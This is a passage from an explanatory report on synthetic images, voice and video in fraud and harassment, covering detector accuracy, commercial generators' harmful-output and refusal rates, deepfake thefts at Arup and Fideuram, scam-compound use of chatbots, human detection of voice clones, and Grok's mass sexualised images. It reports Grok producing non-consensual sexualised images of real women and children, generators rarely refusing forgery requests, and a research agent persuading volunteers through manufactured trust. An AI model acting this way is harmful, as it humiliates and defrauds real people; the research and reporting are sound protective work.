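Leng and colleagues also tested whether images from unified models are harder to detect as fake. They took 2,000 ordinary captions from two collections of photographs, generated an image for each caption with each model, and ran the 14,000 images through four detectors, two of them commercial. The detectors generally caught fewer images from the unified models. The gap was largest for the research detector AIorNot-SigLIP2. On one of the collections, it caught 47.8% of Janus's images and 60.0% of VILA-U's, compared with more than 81% for both diffusion models.

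Much of this gap arose because the detectors had been trained mostly on diffusion images. The researchers retrained another detector, DE-FAKE, on 42,000 images, half real and half from all seven generators. It then recognised more than 90% of the images from each generator. When they trained it only on fakes from Janus, it became almost perfect on Janus images but did poorly on the others. Detector developers therefore need examples from many generators, including new ones as they appear.

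The retrained detector was also less accurate on the unified models' images when the researchers used longer, more descriptive captions. Its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow's images and from 98.2% to 87.7% on VILA-U's, but stayed near 99.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Leng and colleagues believe that the unified models used the extra detail to make more realistic pictures. The detector may instead have learned only from images with short captions, in which case further training could restore its accuracy.

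Detectors are also less accurate on images from current commercial models. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent detectors that had scored between 90.6% and 98.3% on older test sets. They scored between 57.2% and 82.5% on a set with images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and between 72.3% and 81.1% on one with images from Google's Nano Banana 2. Half the images in each of these two sets were real, so guessing would score 50%.

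Not all of that decline is due to the generators. The researchers had shrunk, compressed and blurred the images to imitate sharing online, and one detector wrongly labelled 80.6% of real natural photographs as fake. The study also didn't test a diffusion model under the same conditions, so it shows that detectors trained on older images become outdated quickly, but not that unified models are the cause. As in the CISPA study, training on the new images helped. The researchers' own detector scored between 87.9% and 96.1%, depending on the generator and type of image.

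### Commercial products and fraud

The CISPA study tested small open models with their safeguards off, while most people use commercial products that have filters. Lee and colleagues compared open and commercial models on harmful text-to-image requests. GPT-5 produced harmful images 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 did so 44.0% of the time, while the rates for the 12 open models ranged from 42.6% to 73.1%. Filters appear to help, but they do not fully prevent a capable model from producing harmful images.

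On the more complicated task of combining several images, GPT-5's rate rose to 34.8%, but the rate for OmniGen2, an open model, fell from 55.8% to 26.1%. OmniGen2 may have been unable to carry out the harder instructions, which would be the same kind of accidental safety that Leng and colleagues found in diffusion models.

Lee and colleagues found little sign that understanding requests better helps a model refuse to make harmful images. GPT-5 itself usually refused harmful requests for text, but when the output was an image, every refusal from GPT-5 and Gemini came from the surrounding system blocking the request. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) suggests a possible reason. In its experiments, Janus Pro could still draw subjects it had learned to refuse in text.

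Another limit of the CISPA study is that sexual and violent prompts are a poor guide to fraud. A fake receipt contains nothing offensive, so a filter for nudity or blood won't catch it. Removing harmful training images also does little, because a model can learn what a receipt looks like from real ones. But a forged document needs accurate text and a plausible layout, so comprehension may matter even more for fraud than for sexual images.

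In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for pictures that are harmful because of how people could use them, such as false records, imitation app screens and dangerous instructions, and sent them to 11 commercial generators. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%.

Three AI models then judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how fully each image achieved its harmful purpose. GPT Image 2 scored highest with 4.93 and Wan 2.7 Image lowest with 3.68. Google's original Nano Banana scored 3.93, and the later Nano Banana Pro 4.84. Generators that followed prompts more closely also tended to score higher for harm, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Some of this correlation is true by definition, because following a request for a forged record means producing one. Even so, the refusal rates indicate that the most capable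 generators' better understanding did not lead them to refuse many of these requests.

Zhu and colleagues also asked people to compare the images with text versions of the same material, and the raters judged the images more useful for the harmful purpose. This is some evidence that image generation adds to what a text-only chatbot could do. The comparison does not measure how much risk the generator adds compared with image editors or earlier generators, and the raters judged how useful the images looked without testing them on a bank or an insurer.

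## How much fraud involves synthetic voice and video?

The closest thing to an official count comes from the United States, and it covers every use of AI in fraud, including text. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of the total). Synthetic voice and video account for an unknown share of these complaints and losses. The FBI did not record mentions of AI in the two previous years, so the figures cannot show a trend.

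Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. The table compares it with other types of crime. In business email compromise, fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending them money.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
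| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All complaints mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The 26 types of crime on the FBI's full list together account for only 13,496 of the AI complaints and $799 million of the losses. The average AI complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because so many AI complaints involve investment fraud.

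The FBI's descriptions give a rough idea of which media matter. Romance scammers mainly use AI for fake profiles and scripts. Cloned voices are central to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to these. Investment fraudsters use AI both to write thousands of different conversations and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse a scheme. Investment fraud, the largest category, is therefore the hardest to divide between text and synthetic media. All other AI-related losses total $261 million, or 1.3% of all reported losses.

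### Why the count could be too high or too low

The FBI labels any complaint that mentions AI as "AI Related". A complaint about losing money on a trading platform that advertised an "AI" algorithm could count, even if the fraudsters generated nothing with AI. The total also includes the whole loss in each case, however small AI's part.

On the other hand, victims who do not recognise a synthetic voice or face are unlikely to mention AI. The FBI notes that investment losses exceeded $8 billion, while only $632 million had a reported link to AI, and takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. But the gap would be just as large if most of those scams used no AI.

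Many victims also don't report their losses. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* cites congressional researchers' estimate that fewer than 5% of voice-cloning victims do. If that is right, the $5 million reported from distress scams could represent $100 million or more in actual losses. That would still equal only about 0.5% of all losses reported in 2025, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, points out that people under-report other frauds too.

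A few large thefts could change estimates of how much companies lose to deepfake fraud. US prosecutors have charged three people over a scheme that allegedly took $129 million by using deepfakes to impersonate chief executives and lawyers, according to Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026). The alleged victims include hospitals and banks, as reported in Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the sum in Australian dollars. The alleged total is more than four times what American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in all of 2025.

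According to a Milan court, the transfers in a single fraud against a bank in February 2026 came to €95.18 million (about $108 million). That is more than three times the FBI's figure for American businesses, so either the FBI's figure is far too low or cases like this one are exceptional.

Growth rates from security companies are less useful than any of these numbers. PYMNTS repeats a claim that deepfake voice-phishing attacks in the United States rose by 1,600% in a single quarter. That could mean a rise from 1 attack to 17, or from 1,000 to 17,000.

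### Two thefts from companies

In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call that appeared to include a senior officer of the company. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, according to PwC's *THE Fraud Trend to Watch in 2026 and Beyond*. VSquare, a Central European news outlet, reported that the attackers had trained AI models on publicly available videos and that the employee made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million.

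The employee probably relied on the call to check the request. Seeing a manager's face used to be good evidence that the manager was there, and seeing several familiar people would have seemed even more convincing. But all of this evidence came through a single call that the attackers controlled. If the employee had phoned the senior officer on a number from the company's own directory, the fraud would probably have failed. A rule requiring a second person to confirm large payments independently could also have stopped it, and there were several chances to apply one across the 15 transfers.

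Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, lost more money to a fraud that used less synthetic media. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) reconstructs the theft from the Milan court's seizure decree. It began on 23 February 2026, when Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Intesa's chief executive. The message described an urgent, secret acquisition of a foreign bank. The chairman noticed that the number was different from the one he knew, but the familiar tone and references persuaded him.

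A man posing as a real lawyer at A&O Shearman then contacted the chairman. He sent a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, followed by eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. The callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Meanwhile, someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive messaged its head of finance, telling him to expect an urgent request from the chairman. The chairman's request then seemed to confirm the message.

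Fideuram sent €4.98 million on the first day, about €47.6 million on the second and €42.6 million on the third. That day Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, warned Fideuram that the transfers looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered the €42.6 million, which had gone to Hong Kong, and €13.1 million remained blocked at Banco BPI. About €39.5 million was still missing, although Reuters' sources put the figure at €36 million.

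Both men had some form of confirmation, but the fraudsters had supplied it. If the chairman had called Intesa's chief executive on the number he already had, the fraud would probably have ended on the first day. The head of finance could have stopped it with a similar call to his own chief executive. The cloned voice may have added little, since the fraudsters carried out most of the deception through text messages and forged documents. The voice would have mattered most if the chairman already knew what the lawyer sounded like.

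Other cases suggest that fraud can succeed with a cloned voice and no video. A Swiss businessman sent several million francs to an account in Asia after two weeks of calls from someone who sounded like a trusted business partner, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. An attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive failed, even though the voice reproduced his regional accent. According to PYMNTS, the call ended when an executive asked a question only the real chief executive could have answered. This kind of check can work even if the victim does not recognise that the voice is fake.

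### What synthetic media make cheaper

A fraudster's average gain from approaching one target is roughly p × L − c, where p is the chance that the target pays, L is the amount paid and c is the cost of the attempt. In company fraud, L is so large that the cost of generating a voice hardly matters, and synthetic voice and video are valuable because they can raise p. If a cloned voice raised the chance of obtaining Fideuram's first payment from 1% to 2%, the extra percentage point would be worth 0.01 × €4.98 million = €49,800.

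Fraudsters who target the general public contact many people, most of whom pay nothing, so c matters much more. They have to make contact, gain trust, keep up a conversation and collect the money.

Fraudsters could already contact thousands of people easily by sending them all the same message. Language models let them vary each message and translate it into the target's language. Synthetic video can also attract victims, as when a celebrity appears to recommend an investment.

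Synthetic voice and video help fraudsters most in gaining a victim's trust. PYMNTS reports a World Economic Forum estimate that cloning a voice takes 20 to 30 seconds of audio, and that making a convincing video deepfake takes 45 minutes with free software. A fraudster who once needed a skilled mimic can now use a short recording of the real person.

Conversation with victims takes the most labour. *Fraud call centres targeting EU citizens shut down*, from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, describes call centres that paid operators about €800 a month plus commission. Victims of their false investment offers lost an estimated €50 million or more. Google charges $0.07 per second for video from Omni 1.2, so €800 (about $910) would buy 3.6 hours of generated video. Video is therefore an expensive replacement for a person talking all day, but a few minutes at the right moment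 cost little. Text is much cheaper to generate, and many scams consist almost entirely of text.

Payment has changed least. Fraudsters still need bank accounts or cryptocurrency to move the money before a bank notices, and the Fideuram thieves lost access to more than half of the money they stole. In the FBI's figures, 74% of AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency. Deepfakes can help fraudsters pass the identity checks for opening a bank account. VSquare mentions that in 2025 the authorities broke up a Hong Kong network that used deepfakes and stolen documents to do this.

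### How scam compounds use AI

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how fraudsters divide this work. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams, mostly in compounds in Southeast Asia. In these scams, workers befriend or court a victim online for weeks and then promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Of the interviewees, 115 had done low-level work, and most of those were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

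In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust. They followed scripts and worked almost entirely by text. Once a victim trusted them, they had to pass the conversation to senior staff, who persuaded the victim to invest.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed after that said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to improve their wording, translate messages and draft replies. At least three-quarters of these interviewees also described the use of synthetic faces and voices. For example, workers used face swaps in brief video calls to reassure victims who wanted to see the person they were messaging.

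None of the interviewees described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that forced labour still cost less than access to the models. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as models get cheaper and police raids make compounds harder to run. The interviews ended in 2025 and models have improved considerably since then, so automation may already have gone further. The researchers recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

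### Can AI hold the conversation by itself?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build trust on its own. They told volunteers that the study was about online relationships and would involve chatting with two people for seven days. One of the two was actually an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Participants chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, only by text. On the last day, both partners tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fraudulent investment platform.

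Of the 32 volunteers who started the main study, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more than the human partners (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners, a difference of about six people.

The human partners were a weak comparison because they were university staff with six hours of training, whereas compound workers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred one of them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people rejecting it as a machine. It is weaker evidence of how much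 money such a model could steal, because installing a free app is much easier to agree to than sending money to a stranger.

The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular moderation filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message is friendly and harmless when read individually. In this experiment, neither the AI's success nor the filters' failure depended on synthetic voice or video.

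### New frauds or cheaper old ones

The Fideuram case supports the view that AI mostly makes old frauds cheaper and more convincing. Williams describes an earlier ring whose members posed as executives and persuaded employees to send money for "secret" takeovers. A US court sentenced one member to 43 months in prison in 2018, before voice cloning was widely available. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, similarly argues that the fake lawyer's most useful line in the alleged $129 million scheme was a reason not to ask anyone else. A request for secrecy keeps the victim from checking, and it works in an email as well as in a deepfake. Of the losses to business email compromise reported to the FBI, 99% were in complaints that did not mention AI.

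Others see live synthetic video as the start of new kinds of fraud because it defeats checks that used to work, but evidence from scam compounds gives this view only limited support. A romance scammer whose victim asks for a video call can use a face swap, but Gressel and colleagues found that some operators instead put a real person in front of the camera for a few minutes. The victim has never met the person in the profile, so anyone with a suitable appearance can play the part, and a face swap saves the cost of that stand-in.

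The fakes at Arup had to resemble particular people, so a stand-in would not have worked. Synthetic video adds something new in such cases, but Arup is evidence for live video only if the fakes responded to the employee in real time. The call could have used recordings, especially if most of the participants said little. Remote job interviews may be another example. The FBI describes applicants with synthetic or disguised voices who mainly want access to a company's network, so the reported losses may miss much of the harm.

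The first view fits most of the money in the available records, while the second fits a small number of very large thefts and some harms that loss figures omit. So far, neither depends on any-to-any models. The Arup and Fideuram thefts took place before Google released Omni and OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, and Omni's short clips are of little use in a live conversation. These products could more easily have helped with the letterhead and power of attorney that reassured Fideuram's chairman.

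## Can people recognise a cloned voice or face?

People cannot recognise synthetic voices and faces reliably enough to protect themselves that way. In three recent studies, listeners who were trying to spot synthetic voices missed between 29% and 70% of them. In another experiment, listeners who did not know that any voices were synthetic usually mistook a clone for the person it copied.

These results cover both whether a voice sounds human and whether it sounds like a particular person, two questions that people often confuse. A clone could sound natural without resembling its target, or resemble the target despite a slightly robotic tone. A parent who answers a call from someone claiming to be their daughter is mainly judging the resemblance, because few people expect a caller's voice to be synthetic.

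### What a clone copies and what it misses

A voice clone imitates a speaker's pitch, tone and accent but not their knowledge, so a person or a language model has to supply the content. Early synthetic voices were recognisable by their unnatural rhythm, robotic tone or breaks between sounds, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Modern clones still lose some of a voice's distinctive features. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* suggests that they smooth out accents and speaking styles. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes a test in which AI copied healthy voices well but rough, strained or breathy ones less well.

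Live face-swapping software tracks the face in front of a camera and replaces it with someone else's, frame by frame. The movements and expressions still come from the person on camera. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists the flaws that remain, including flicker, errors around the edge of the face, and a likeness that weakens at extreme angles.

Phone and video calls hide some of these flaws. A traditional phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies, so it loses detail that might distinguish a clone from the real voice. Video compression blurs skin and edges, and a viewer can easily blame a flicker on a weak connection. However, *Digital Lyrebirds*, an experimental study of voice clones, found that people trusted clones more when the audio was clearer.

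### Does it sound like the person?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both questions on the same voices. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two recordings each with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall.

In the first experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not just saying "same" to everything.

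The listeners had just heard the real voice, which should have made differences easier to notice than from memory, but none of them had known the speaker for years, as a parent or colleague would. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of these people and 47 strangers rate the results. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy and competent than the recordings, while people who knew the speaker rated the clones lower or about the same. Their ratings rose when a clone seemed closer to the original. Familiarity therefore seems to offer some protection, but probably less as clones improve. The study measured impressions, so it doesn't show how many friends a clone would have fooled.

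Knowing the speaker can also distract a listener from how the voice sounds. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a listener who decided a recording was really Donald Trump because the speaker was an "idiot".

### Does it sound human?

In their second experiment, Barrington and colleagues played single clips to 300 other people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. Listeners did better than chance, but they judged 39% of the clones to be real.

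Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that people were even less able to tell the difference. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and a clone of each. They labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones "human", a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well people separate two categories, regardless of their general tendency to answer "human". It equals z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of real voices and clones labelled human, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is about 0.31 − 0.20 ≈ 0.1, and a score of 0 means no ability to tell the two apart.

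Synthetic voices that did not copy anyone were easier to spot, and a separate group of 50 listeners labelled only 41% of them human. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, including the real ones, so listeners lacked some of the cues they might use on a real call.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) is the largest listening study. In its online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about recordings, including output from 138 speech systems. The table compares the results; random guessing would score 50%.

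| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic voices recognised | Real voices recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% | 64.1% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a mixed set | 50 | 30% | 72% | 51% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 68.7% |

Müller and Choong's average is higher partly because many of their fakes came from older types of system. Listeners caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest kind for a fraudster to obtain.

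In a 2021 version of the game, players recognised 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real voices. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. They may be right, but the real recordings in the two versions came at least partly from different collections, and better fakes can make people doubt real voices even if their attitudes haven't changed. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners labelled the real voices human 81% of the time when the fakes were unconvincing, and 62% of the time when the same real voices appeared alongside clones.

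*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 people could tell synthetic voices from human ones in the opening lines of fraudulent calls about banks, taxes and prizes. They were right only 37.5% of the time. This is below chance, which suggests that they relied on misleading cues, and many said they had listened for pauses, filler words and emotion. But the study used just two synthetic and two human voices, so one unusually stiff human speaker could have changed the result a lot. The synthetic voices also did not imitate real people.

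*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found an average accuracy of 55.5%. Accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video and 53.2% for images. The 95% interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, which is consistent with both guessing and fairly good performance. These results are better summarised as varying greatly with the fakes and the task than as being "as good as chance".

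Practice has helped only a little. Müller and Choong's players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, although the better players may have kept playing longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

### Faces and video

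Newer image generators do not always make more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people real photographs and images from one of five generators. Before any training, people judging single images were right 56.5% to 58% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a specialised face generator from 2020, and 75% to 82% of the time when they were made through GPT-5. The GPT-5 faces often looked too polished, which was easier to notice than the small local errors in the older images.

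Guo and colleagues also gave participants a short lesson. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.9% among people who learned about the typical flaws of GPT-5 images, while a general lesson on fake faces left accuracy on these images almost unchanged (75.1% before and 75.7% after). The specific lesson will become outdated when the generator changes, and OpenAI has since released a new one. The faces also didn't belong to real people, so the experiment tested whether a face looked real, which is less relevant to impersonation than whether it looks like a particular person, such as the viewer's manager. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found an average accuracy of 56.1% across 36 studies of still faces.

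For video, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that viewers judged more than a quarter of the fake clips and 88% of the genuine ones to be real. The rate for fakes ranged from about 8% to 32% depending on the category of video. These viewers did better than most of the listeners above, but they only had to judge finished clips, while a person on a work call also has to follow the conversation.

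People who are good at detecting AI-generated content in one medium may not be good at it in another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested people on faces and voices in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* and found that skill with faces did not carry over to voices.

### Impersonating officials

In mid-June 2025, someone posed as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, on the messaging service Signal. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor, as Lee reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (2025). The impostor left voicemails for two of them and sent another a text message with an invitation to talk on Signal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). In a cable of 3 July, the State Department said the impostor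 was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts.

One official told Lee that the attempts had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". They could have failed even with a convincing voice, because a foreign minister has staff who can contact the State Department, and a first message from an unfamiliar account is suspicious in itself. Voicemail suited the impostor, who could prepare the message in advance and didn't have to answer questions. The invitation to move to Signal might have led to a live conversation, which would have been harder to fake.

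A few weeks earlier, someone had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers, though the calls did not come from her number. The contact list may have mattered as much as the voice, because the impostor could use it to learn whom she knew.

More cases followed in 2026. Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, his children and a bodyguard. They allegedly used cloned voices to extort "substantial amounts of money" from judges, governors and employees of the presidency (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). In the United States, police said that scammers had cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, 2026). Sheriffs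 are usually well known only locally, so this case suggests that impostors no longer limit themselves to national figures. Impostors can find plenty of recordings of such officials in public speeches and interviews.

### Remote identity checks

Banks and other services that open accounts online often ask customers to photograph an identity document and then show their face to a camera. Software compares the face with the document and uses "liveness detection" to try to establish that a live person is present. Some systems only examine the picture for signs of manipulation. Others also ask the customer to perform a random sequence of actions, such as turning their head. A prerecorded video cannot follow these instructions, but a live face swap can, because a real person is making the movements.

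Firc and colleagues tested whether asking people to move still helps expose face swaps. Six volunteers completed 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which one of two tools swapped their face live. When the volunteers sat still, a detector scored the swapped session as more suspicious in 87.8% of all possible pairs of one swapped and one genuine session. When they moved as instructed, the figure rose to 98.8%, probably because movement exposed more flaws in the swap.

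Changing expression made no clear difference to detection, and against one of the tools, one type of action that had exposed older face swaps worked worse than sitting still. Each action also took longer in the face-swap sessions, typically by about a second, which gives the service another clue.

The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 face swaps and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a bank account and 100 of them use a face swap. At these rates, the system would stop about 97 of the 100, but it would also reject 99,900 × 4/36 = 11,100 honest applicants. More than 99% of the rejections would be mistakes, so the bank would need staff or a second test to recheck them. The test had only six volunteers, so the true rates could be quite different. Firc and colleagues recommend that services retest their checks as face-swapping tools change.

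Even if an identity check fails, a bank can delay or block a payment that looks unusual, as a Portuguese bank's warning showed in the Fideuram case. Blocking payments works whether or not anyone recognises a synthetic face. In India, a national reporting system that helps to stop fraudulent transfers had saved more than 111 billion rupees from online financial fraud of every kind by the end of June 2026, according to government figures that Seth cites in *When your voice is no longer proof* (2026).

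### A voice that answers, with a face to match

A live impersonation currently needs a voice clone, a face swap if it is on video, and someone or something to choose the words. An any-to-any model could eventually do all three and speak a language that the impostor doesn't know. If the target has never heard the real person speak that language, they would have less to compare the clone with. Recognition can also be weak in languages other than English. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, 54 Spanish and Japanese speakers were right 59.1% of the time.

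Experiments have demonstrated most of these parts separately. Firc and colleagues used live face swaps with a person supplying the movements. Bhatti and colleagues describe earlier tests in which ViKing, a research system that joined a language model to synthetic speech and a phone connection, often got people to disclose sensitive information. Lavan and colleagues mention a harmless version in real use, an AI persona called Daisy that the phone company O2 created to waste scammers' time in conversation.

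The criminal cases are simpler. Rubio's impostor left recorded messages, and humans still ran the scams that Gressel and colleagues studied. The two leading any-to-any products are also poorly suited to live conversation.

A single model that combined voice, face and language would mostly add convenience for an impostor who already speaks the target's language, since they can use separate tools for the voice and face. It would help more if the impostor doesn't speak the language or wants to run many calls at once.

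Adding a matching face to a cloned voice also gives the target more to check, because the lips, expression and voice all have to agree. Barrington and colleagues cite a study of fabricated political speeches in which people judged full video more accurately than audio alone. A model that composes its own answers may also pause noticeably before speaking. The quality of the call probably determines whether the face reassures people more than it exposes the fake.

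### Realism, urgency and calling back

Recognising a cloned voice would matter less if victims believe the story more than the voice, and there is some evidence that they do. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied even after expressing suspicion, so the scammers clearly did not need a more convincing voice to deceive them.

But *Digital Lyrebirds* found that the cloned voice itself increased trust, and that telling people it was AI-generated did not reduce this effect. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) found that varying the instructions, emotional priming and labels that accompanied recordings had no significant effect on how well 47 listeners spotted synthetic speech. That experiment measured recognition, though, and urgency may matter most when someone has to decide whether to pay.

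Many frauds rely on both a familiar voice and an urgent story. Seth describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call from someone who sounded exactly like his acquaintance Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in hospital and urgently needed money, and the man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. He would probably have asked more questions if the caller had been a stranger, and he would have had no reason to hurry without the emergency.

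The man then contacted the real Ajoy, who had never made the call. Contacting him before the payment would have stopped the fraud. In Skai.gr's *ΕΛΑΣ* (2026), Greek police likewise advise people to end the call, reveal nothing, and phone the relative or agency themselves. Seth adds that people should use a number already saved in their phone.

The evidence for calling back comes from cases like this one and from reasoning, which is weaker than evidence from a trial. The real person may not answer, and a story about an accident or an arrest would explain their silence. A family or company can also agree on a password in advance and ask for it during the call itself, though the evidence for this is of the same kind. The password does the same job as the question that exposed the fake Ferrari chief executive, but nobody has to think of a question under pressure. It fails if people forget it,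 share it too widely or feel too embarrassed to ask a frightened relative for it.

Barrington and colleagues also suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted speech and 56.7% for scripted speech. However, the six recordings in the main experiment that every listener judged correctly were all real, and five were unscripted. A longer conversation may therefore be more useful for confirming a genuine caller than for exposing a fake one.

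## What has image editing by chatbot done to sexual harassment?

Sexual harassment, unlike fraud, does not depend on deception. A sexualised picture of a real woman can humiliate her even if every viewer knows that AI made it, so the ability to recognise fakes does little to protect her. How easily people can make such pictures and who sees them matter more, and chatbots that edit photographs have changed both. The clearest evidence comes from Grok, a chatbot that posted an estimated three million sexualised images on the social network X in 11 days around New Year 2026. Dedicated nudification sites were already in use and remain popular, so while the Grok case is strong evidence that a mainstream product can increase public harassment, it is weaker evidence about the total number of fake sexual images.

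### What happened on X

Anyone on X could address Grok's account in a public post and get a public reply. In late 2025, xAI, which owns X and makes Grok, added a feature that let users alter photographs of real people with a short instruction, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually.

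Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary X users. One of them demanded on 5 January that the account delete a sexualised picture of her, adding, "I didn’t give you my permission". The next day, X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

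X first restricted the account on 8 January, limiting image generation to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X restricted the feature for everyone. It said users could no longer ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

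The research group AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire around the end of December, compared with under 10% by 13–14 January. Charging for access would reduce the number of images more than the share that were sexual, and the wider ban had barely begun, so X had probably added some safeguards before it announced them.

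These restrictions covered Grok's account on X but not its separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that the images available there were far more explicit than those on X. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found explicit deepfakes of prominent women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the links the reporters had found. The investigation does not show how common such images still were.

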